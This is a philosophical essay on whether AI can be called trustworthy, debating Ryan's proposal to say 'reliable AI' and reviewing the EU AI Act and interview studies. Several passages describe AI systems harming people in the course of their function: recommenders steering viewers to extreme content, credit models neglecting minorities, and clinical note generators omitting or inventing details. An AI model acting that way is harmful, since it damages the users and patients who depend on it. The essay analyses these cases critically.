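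An AI system's design function usually agrees with its etiological function, the one that explains why systems of its kind continue to exist. When they conflict, the etiological function takes priority, and the cancer example shows why Simion and Kelp need this rule. A diagnostic system's design could leave it unable to recognise the most ordinary tumours. The system would do everything its designer intended, and if obligations came from design alone, it would be as trustworthy as a system that finds those tumours. But diagnostic systems continue to exist because they detect cancer, so this one fails to meet an obligation. The same reasoning is meant to explain the lists of requirements that governments and companies publish. Software that scores creditworthiness ought to be explainable because people need to know why a bank refused them a mortgage, whereas a patient may gain little from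 a technical explanation of a complicated diagnosis.

One doubt is whether a function creates an obligation in any sense that matters to Ryan. *Beyond the algorithm* attributes a version of this doubt to J. Adam Carter, but Carter set it aside as uncharitable and granted that functions create norms. Dong-yong Choi did argue that having a function does not oblige an AI system to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, reply to him that an artefact need only fulfil its function when it is working normally in normal conditions, so a satnav that nobody installs in a car violates no obligation. Their reply explains what the satnav ought to do, but it does not make the satnav answerable to the driver. A heart that stops has also failed to do what hearts ought to do, and nobody holds it responsible. On Ryan's normative account, a trustee must be able to understand an expectation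 and take the blame for failing to meet it, and having a function does not give an AI system either ability.

Rune Nyrup shares Simion and Kelp's general approach and answers Ryan directly. He points out that people already speak of trustworthy products and trustworthy data, and that fantasy novels have trusty swords and steeds. This usage doesn't lead anyone to think that swords have feelings, nor does it diminish trust between friends. Ryan could respond that AI is different because it takes over tasks that people used to do, such as diagnosing tumours, so calling it trustworthy is more likely to mislead. Nyrup replies that a risk of misunderstanding is a reason to develop a better theory of trustworthiness, and that excluding AI from it would be arbitrary. This is persuasive as a point about language, but neither he nor Ryan offers evidence on how many people the word misleads in the meantime.

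Nyrup's objections to Simion and Kelp are more damaging than his objection to Ryan. Software that recommends videos or products has the function of holding people's attention and selling them things. It does this very well, and its success explains why companies keep building it, so it functions properly on both counts. It may also encourage compulsive viewing and steer people towards extreme content. His second case is credit scoring. A lender wants a model that predicts defaults accurately overall, and the most efficient way to get one is sometimes to fit the majority closely and treat a small minority's data as noise. This can happen even if the data are accurate and representative. Such a model fulfils its function, but it is the sort of system that led people to call for trustworthy AI.

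Carter used the YouTube recommender to pose a dilemma for the account. If every function creates obligations, a recommender that keeps people watching by promoting conspiracy theories counts as fully trustworthy. If only the function of representing things accurately creates them, the account covers cancer diagnosis and face recognition but excludes most other AI, including harmless programs that write code.

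Kelp and Simion accept that all functions count. On their view, the recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching but not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, since that was never its function. They defend this result by comparing the recommender to a trustworthy gang member, who promptly carries out the killing his boss orders. His act is abhorrent, but it counts in favour of his being a trustworthy gang member. They say moral norms govern whether we should use or modify the recommender and have no bearing on how trustworthy it is.

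The comparison undermines their account, because the gang member is trustworthy to his boss but his victim has no reason to trust him. YouTube's system functions to serve the company, so a viewer is not in the boss's position and may be the one it harms. As Nyrup had pointed out, a user can count on a knife that works properly because the knife serves whoever holds it, but companies build many digital systems to serve interests opposed to the user's. Calling these systems trustworthy without specifying to whom does not help the people the expert group wanted to reassure.

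Nyrup proposes keeping the idea of obligations but changing their source. An AI system takes part in a social practice, such as medical diagnosis, and its obligations come from the norms that *should* govern its role there, taking into account how its arrival changes the practice. A diagnosis is used to select a treatment, but it also helps patients understand their condition and decide what to do. The software need not explain the diagnosis if doctors still can, but it acquires an obligation to explain itself if they hand over so much of the thinking that they no longer understand the case. This account ties trustworthiness to the interests of the people affected without ascribing consciousness or moral responsibility to a program.

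Nyrup admits that some practices serve unjust ends, so he would need to add moral commitments that he has not worked out. Kelp and Simion object that robots replaced people in factories long ago, and that it is implausible to hold those robots to moral norms just because they do a human job. Nyrup could answer that the norms apply to the role and that people are responsible for making sure the system meets them. But then the obligation that matters belongs to the hospital or the manufacturer, as Ryan said.

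### Trusting the people around the system

Philip Nickel accepts this consequence. According to the survey *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, he holds that doctors trust an AI application when they give it some of their own discretion, for example by letting it estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery, and expect it to work as it should. In his view, the moral obligation concerns the application but falls on its designers and developers, whom doctors trust through it. The survey objects that this leaves it unclear whether anyone trusts the AI at all. Starke and colleagues try to avoid this problem by crediting AI with a minimal sort of agency. They compare it to the Berlin key, which helps make people lock their doors because they cannot take it out of the lock until they do. But a key cannot be held responsible for influencing behaviour in this way, so this kind of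 agency does not meet Ryan's requirement.

Fei Song agrees with Ryan that trustworthiness requires goodwill and that present AI can be reliable but not trustworthy. She argues that the proper object of trust is a network that includes the technology, its designers, the companies and the surrounding institutions. The network is trustworthy if the software is reliable and the people and institutions are trustworthy. Ryan could accept almost all of this, since he had already argued that trusting a whole does not mean trusting each of its parts.

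Kelp and Simion raise two objections to Song. A network can treat a group unjustly even if everyone in it means well and every component works, as happens with systemic racism, and Song's conditions would tell that group to trust it. This is a serious problem for her. They also argue that if it is strange to say that software betrayed us, it is just as strange to say it of a network, and they doubt that it is so strange. Their example, from Hawley, is a colleague who brings spare sandwiches to work every day. You can predict that he will bring them, but you are not entitled to expect it of him, so you cannot feel betrayed on the day he doesn't. They suggest that betrayal involves expectations supported by a norm, and since norms govern how AI should function, AI can betray us. The example shows that betrayal requires a norm, but it may well require more, since the same reasoning implies that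 a kettle betrays its owner when it fails to boil.

They also argue from need. Some AI systems are now much better than doctors at diagnosing certain cancers, and people who do not trust these systems may refuse to rely on them and be worse off. They conclude that an account of trustworthiness should allow that AI can be trustworthy. But the harm they describe is a reason to want patients to use good software, and it does not show what trustworthiness is. Evidence that the software works would persuade patients to use it.

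In 2026, *Beyond the algorithm* developed Song's account by asking how to judge a network whose parts differ in quality. It distinguishes four parts: the technology, the developers, the professionals who use it, and the legal and social system. It ranks their qualities by priority, with the reliability of the technology first, and sets a minimum for each. A network that falls below a high-priority minimum is untrustworthy, however good the rest of it is. Above the minimums, strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another.

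The paper applies its formula to two imaginary breast cancer programs. The first is 95 percent accurate, but its developers show no clear commitment to fairness or openness, the doctors lack training and there is no settled law on liability. The second is less than 70 percent accurate, but it has good liability rules and honest developers who publish its limitations, though its doctors are also poorly trained. Both programs fail, and the second is less trustworthy because it fails on reliability. The paper recognises that many readers will prefer the second, and offers to adjust the formula so that it comes out ahead. It also allows that the second program could count as trustworthy if its developers restricted its use clearly enough and the law protected patients. This flexibility makes the formula better suited to setting out a judgement than to reaching one. Its minimums do, however, prevent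 a company from offsetting a poor product with a good ethics policy.

### General-purpose assistants

Most of these examples concern systems with one job, and Ryan limited his argument to such systems. General-purpose assistants are a problem for his critics as well as for him, partly because it is hard to say what their function is. In 2023 Carter described ChatGPT as optimised for fluent conversation, even at the expense of accuracy, although people often used it to look up facts. On Simion and Kelp's account, such a system could be a trustworthy conversationalist without any obligation to be right. People also delegate work to an assistant largely to avoid supervising it, so Ferrario, Loi and Viganò's definition will count much carelessness as trust. McIntyre, Conover and Russo (2025), in *A Network Approach to Public Trust in Generative AI*, argue that technical and legal measures like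 the European Commission's do not fully account for the social complexity of these systems.

In October 2026 Hanhart and Zohar reported that text-generating AI systems were entering clinical documentation, where they may leave out or invent details that matter to a patient's care. If a doctor has such a system write up her consultations, a more capable model directly improves competence, one of Ryan's five components of trust, and gives her better grounds for confidence, another of the five. It also changes a third, vulnerability, though not always for the better. Each note will contain fewer mistakes, but the doctor will probably read the notes less carefully and hand over more of her work, so a mistake may go further before anyone notices. The patient bears much of this risk without having chosen the system.

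Making an AI assistant's clinical notes more accurate would not settle questions of motive or betrayal. Even if the assistant never omits an allergy, that does not mean it acts out of concern for the patient. If it does omit one, the clinician still has to answer for the record.

Greater capability does bear on one part of the motive component, the requirement that the trustee judge whether to do what others expect of it, as in Ryan's case of the kidnapped politician. *Beyond the algorithm* describes a similar requirement in the Confucian virtue of *xin*, which concerns keeping one's word but also requires judging whether a promise still ought to be kept. Someone who promised to help a friend and then learns that the friend has committed murder should withhold the help. The paper accepts that language models may imitate verbal commitments, but denies that this amounts to *xin* unless it is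 based on ethical understanding.

A fraud-detection program could not attempt this sort of judgement. An assistant that can discuss whether to keep a confidence, and give sensible reasons, at least does something that resembles it, so Ryan would need to argue for a premise he could take for granted in 2020. He would have a stronger case on blame. If the assistant reveals a secret it should have kept, the person who confided in it can complain to the company and perhaps claim compensation, but she has no comparable way to hold the assistant itself to account.

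## Whether laws and guidelines should say "trustworthy", 2021 to 2026

Ryan's proposal to replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" is about wording and can be judged separately from his argument about trust. Someone who agrees that software cannot be trustworthy might still keep the phrase as a label for well-tested systems with accountable people behind them, while someone who disagrees might want it out of official documents because it misleads the public. The choice for a law or guideline should depend on how each word would affect what firms, officials and users do.

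### What "reliable" leaves out

Zanotti and colleagues start from this practical question and ask what the notion of trustworthy AI is for, rather than choosing a theory of trust and testing AI against it. Six of the Guidelines' seven requirements concern matters other than technical performance, so Zanotti and colleagues conclude that the word "trustworthy" is useful because it covers what measures of performance leave out. Ryan's view would rule out using the word for AI, and the rival view, that trust is a prediction of performance, would make it add nothing to "reliable". Either view would leave only reliability, which they think is not enough.

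Their example is software that distinguishes cancerous skin lesions from harmless ones. In tests, such systems match or outperform doctors. But a system trained and tested on too few images from one group of patients may be dangerous for that group, and some systems perform significantly worse on dark skin. It is also virtually impossible to reconstruct how the software reached a particular diagnosis. This makes it harder to say who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis, or how far doctors should let the software decide the treatment.

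The point about dark skin supports the objection less than it seems to. A detector that often misses cancers on dark skin is unreliable for those patients, even if it is accurate on average, and Ryan could criticise it for that. Explanation and oversight are better examples, because a detector could be equally accurate for all patients and still leave them with no explanation and nobody to complain to. Ryan deals with such problems by separately demanding that organisations be trustworthy. The objection therefore shows that "reliable AI" cannot replace everything covered by "trustworthy AI", but Ryan can accept this.

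Zanotti and colleagues distinguish trust in people from trust in AI, so that people can call AI "trustworthy" without ascribing motives to it. Suppose someone climbs a rickety ladder while a colleague, Jessie, holds it. The climber needs Jessie to be reliable, but also has some assurance from Jessie's moral obligation not to let go on purpose. People who depend on AI are also at risk, for example when a court uses software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Their assurance comes from the system's fairness and transparency, its respect for human autonomy, and human oversight. Both kinds of trust require reliability and some ethical assurance for a vulnerable person, but only trust in people requires the one trusted to have motives or obligations. Metzinger's charge of "conceptual nonsense" therefore does not apply to trust in AI.

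Zanotti and colleagues also consider keeping the word "reliable" and widening it to include ethical requirements. They object that this could turn ethics into a design problem and take responsibility away from people, and that reliance does not capture the user's vulnerability. Neither objection is convincing. Their own notion also includes features that engineers design into systems, so it carries the same risk. Reliance can also involve vulnerability, since anyone who relies on a bridge is vulnerable to its collapse.

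Other words have their own problems. "Lawful" was already one of the expert group's three components, but it would be empty as the aim of a statute, since the statute determines what is lawful. It would also leave out any unfairness that the law permits. Ryan's objection applies even more plainly to "responsible", because he denies that AI can bear responsibility. Most readers presumably take "responsible AI" to mean AI that people develop and use responsibly, and if they can do that, they can read "trustworthy AI" in a similar way. Responsible AI UK's workshop report *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) already uses both terms, describing how projects to build "responsible AI" produced toolkits for making it "trustworthy by design". The NHS AI Lab has suggested "appropriate confidence", which describes the user's attitude and allows for degrees. It would suit advice to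 doctors better than a list of duties for manufacturers. A guideline could also name the properties it wants, though its title would be longer.

### The case for dropping the word

Pepijn Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, defends Ryan's conclusion but concedes that arguments like his are open to three objections. Some people experience trust in AI. People also trust animals and institutions, which are not human. And critics of the idea of trusting AI judge it by the standard of trust between humans, although the two may differ.

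His answer draws on work by Jones and Simpson about what trust does for people. A trustworthy person has a further reason to act when she knows that someone is counting on her, so trusting her reduces the risk of depending on her. In a blog post about the article, *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, he points out that a car is no less likely to break down because its driver trusts it, and that YouTube's algorithm does not recommend better videos to people who trust it. Blaming Google Maps for a wrong turn does not change its next route either. Dogs and institutions can respond to trust, so people can trust them. A hospital whose staff were indifferent to their patients' trust would not be trustworthy, even if it delivered perfect care.

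This argument has an advantage over Ryan's, because it explains why people can trust an airline without supposing that the airline has feelings. It also allows trust in dogs, which Ryan rejected. But the argument covers only narrow AI, and it is harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant. A user can tell an assistant that she is counting on it, and this may change its answer. People can dispute whether the assistant is then treating her dependence as a reason or only reacting to the words.

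A law that calls for trustworthy AI is addressed not to the software but to companies and public bodies, which can respond to what people expect of them. This is why Al wants people to direct their trust at developers and users of AI. His argument shows why a guideline should name these people, which it can do whether or not "trustworthy" is in its title.

Ophelia Deroy, also writing in 2023, holds expert committees and public bodies to stricter standards than advertisers, and considers what could justify their use of "trustworthy". The word would be accurate if AI had benevolent intentions or understood moral norms, but there is no agreement that it does, and she knew of no rigorous forecast that it soon would. Officials sometimes adopt popular categories for clarity, as when they treat alcohol separately from drugs. That would justify the word only if the public really thought of AI much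 as it thinks of people. The law treats companies as persons, but a committee relying on this precedent would have to make the analogy explicit, and most do not.

Deroy suspects that many people only half understand their own beliefs about AI. Someone may believe that the spirits of the dead watch the living, that watching requires eyes, and that spirits have no eyes, without considering these beliefs together. In the same way, people may say that a driverless car made a mistake, that mistakes require intentions, and that cars have no intentions. She fears that official talk of trustworthy AI encourages this kind of thinking.

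All the justifications Deroy considers appeal to something that already exists in AI, public opinion or law. Zanotti and colleagues instead propose a new sense of the word for a particular purpose, as legislators often do when they define a term at the start of an act. Deroy's demand for clarity still applies, because a special sense is of little use to readers who have not been told about it. The expert group did badly by this standard because it put benevolence into its glossary. But Deroy concedes that her complaint may apply to the "intelligence" in "artificial intelligence", and a policy strict enough to remove that word would be hard to carry out.

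### Keeping the ability to distrust

In another 2023 contribution, Juri Viehoff treats the dispute as a choice of which concept of trust would serve people best. He thinks it would make little difference whether the concept covered machines if everyone understood it and used it consistently. Ryan's worry arises because people may apply the word to AI while keeping assumptions that fit only human beings. Viehoff replies that people could either stop applying the word to machines or learn that it implies less when they do.

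Viehoff also points out a problem with the narrow concept that its defenders overlook. If AI is not the sort of thing people can trust, they cannot distrust it either, only decline to rely on it. Viehoff thinks people need a stronger response to technology that is hard to understand, that serves a large company's aims rather than theirs, and that they may have little choice about using. A recommender that keeps people watching harmful videos is reliable at its job, so critics can fairly call it "untrustworthy" but not "unreliable".

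Ryan could answer that users should direct their distrust at the company. Often they should, and anger at a recommender may even divert responsibility from the company that built it, as Ryan feared. Viehoff suggests that speaking of trust or distrust in a product could instead lead its designers to accept higher standards, just as people sometimes encourage someone to become trustworthy by trusting them before they have earned it. This works only if the designers notice and care, and he accepts that whether the benefits outweigh the risks is partly an empirical question.

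Freiman shares the critics' concern that the term leads people to hold the wrong things responsible, but in 2022 he predicted that it would survive. By then it had spread from guidelines to legislative plans in the United States, China and the EU. He thought the field had grown too large for philosophers to correct its vocabulary, and that trying would waste limited resources. He advised them to work instead on democratic control of AI and on what public distrust reveals about who holds power. This is a reason not to spend much effort campaigning against the word, but it doesn't justify using it, and someone drafting a new guideline can still choose a better one with no extra effort.

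### The AI Act and the word's rival meanings

The EU kept the term in the AI Act, which it adopted in June 2024. The law's purposes, under Article 1, include promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. In recital 27, part of the explanatory preamble, the legislators recalled the 2019 Guidelines and listed the seven requirements as non-binding principles. They wanted developers to apply these principles where possible, and people drafting voluntary codes of conduct to build on them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk systems and lighten the burdens on smaller firms, but it did not propose changing this statement of purpose.

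The Act does not define "trustworthy", and its binding rules use narrower terms. High-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Some of these are worded as requirements for the system, but Article 16 obliges the provider, which is a person, company or public body, to make sure that the system meets them. Article 26 places further duties on organisations that use such systems. A provider that breaches its obligations can face a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Article 14 also uses Ryan's vocabulary in its warning to the people who oversee a system about "over-relying" on its output.

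The word "trustworthy" has not shifted responsibility from companies to software in the text of this law. Replacing it with "reliable" in Article 1 would leave all of these duties unchanged. Fairness would also remain among the law's aims, because the same sentence covers fundamental rights. The choice of word could still matter when a court interprets an unclear provision in light of the Act's purpose, and it matters more in guidelines and company policies that are not backed by enforceable duties.

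There it can mean very different things. Broniatowski, Joubin and colleagues (2026), in *The epistemologies of trust*, drew on discussions among heads of institutes at George Washington University. They argue that the lack of an agreed definition is no mere technical gap, because people with different worldviews are using the same word. They distinguish four:

- The technocratic view treats trust as a matter of measurement.
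- The relational view treats it as a matter of agency and a social contract.
- The critical view sets trust against power.
- The pragmatic view treats it as ordinary, everyday checking.

They call trust a "boundary object", a sociological term for something that different groups can work with together although each understands it differently. They recommend a framework that acknowledges the contradictions between the four views.

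Ryan's "reliable AI" would suit the technocratic view well, but it would do little to address the complaint that a few companies have too much power, which is some reason to prefer a broader word. With a broader word, however, a company can meet the easiest of the four standards and claim the label. The university's Elliott School reports that Joubin, the second author, sees trust as a dynamic between users and AI applications rather than a property of a machine. If so, no certificate attached to the software could establish that it is trustworthy. Jascha Bareis, in *The trustification of AI*, similarly says that trustworthy AI is made up of several things, including the user's view of AI as a "quasi-other", the network of people and firms around it, government regulation, and rhetoric. A regulator has to choose among these meanings before it can enforce anything, and the EU did so by writing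 specific duties.

### Evidence on the harms Ryan predicted

There is little direct evidence that the phrase "trustworthy AI" has any of the three effects Ryan predicted: anthropomorphism, diverted responsibility and weaker trust between people. Zanotti and colleagues grant that talk of trust might, in principle, lead people to ascribe human abilities to AI, as talk of "understanding" and "reasoning" may do. Deroy adds that people tend to find a statement more believable when it is repeated, so constant mention of trustworthy AI might make AI seem more trustworthy. Neither cites a test of the phrase itself.

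Research is mixed on whether people treat machines as they treat other people. In the studies Deroy reviews, people explained the behaviour of robots and humans in much the same terms, and held a humanoid robot partly accountable for its mistakes. But people returned favours less often to an AI system than to a human stranger, and stopped cooperating once they knew their partner was a bot. Viehoff cites work by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman in which people who thought they could judge AI by its trustworthiness were no more likely than others to hold it fully morally responsible. That counts against Ryan's prediction about responsibility, though it concerns people's existing views, not the effect of official wording.

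These experiments measured responses such as cooperation and blame, but not whether people felt betrayed or only disappointed when a machine failed. Viehoff doubts that the two feelings are so clearly separate. He imagines a violinist whose bow fails during a concert. She feels more than disappointment, though probably not betrayal. He suggests that trust between people often fails in an equally minor way, as when a student misses an appointment. Even a clear experimental result would not settle the conceptual question, because Baier's test concerns which response is appropriate. But it would help show whether people treat machines as though the machines had made promises.

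The most detailed evidence on how people reason about trust in machines comes from interviews. For *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* (2024), Sheir, Manzini and colleagues interviewed people between August 2021 and November 2022 about systems whose behaviour changes as they learn. They list 20 participants (11 end users, eight developers and one other person). Non-developers could first watch a video about one of three technologies: a swarm of robots running a cloakroom, a soft robotic gripper in a warehouse, or delivery drones.

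The participants gave many grounds for trust, including past performance, a friendly appearance, the seller's reputation and social norms. One developer said he might trust cloakroom robots more than human attendants because robots would not go through his pockets. A user felt uneasy about drones because she could not tell what a machine wanted, or whether it wanted anything. Another said he would happily hand over his coat if the cloakroom promised to replace it within ten days should anything go wrong, but he would then be trusting the operator, not the robots. Sheir and colleagues concluded that the most important factors were an identifiable person or organisation to hold accountable and a sense that someone was protecting the user's interests.

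The interviewees talked about trusting machines without forgetting who was responsible for them, which is mildly reassuring about the harm Ryan feared most. But the sample was small, 80 percent male and 85 percent white, and the researchers recruited many participants through a research network on "trustworthy autonomous systems". They also asked everyone about trust and trustworthiness, so the interviews cannot show what people would have said if asked about reliability instead. Sheir and colleagues think banning the language of trust is impractical, and ask writers to make clear whether they mean that a machine works or that its makers are accountable.

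In a simple, direct test, researchers could give two randomly chosen groups the same description of an AI system, calling it "trustworthy" for one group and "reliable" for the other. They could then describe a harmful failure and ask who was to blame. To test Ryan's prediction about trust between people, they would also have to follow participants over time, since reading one description is unlikely to change how much people trust their friends.
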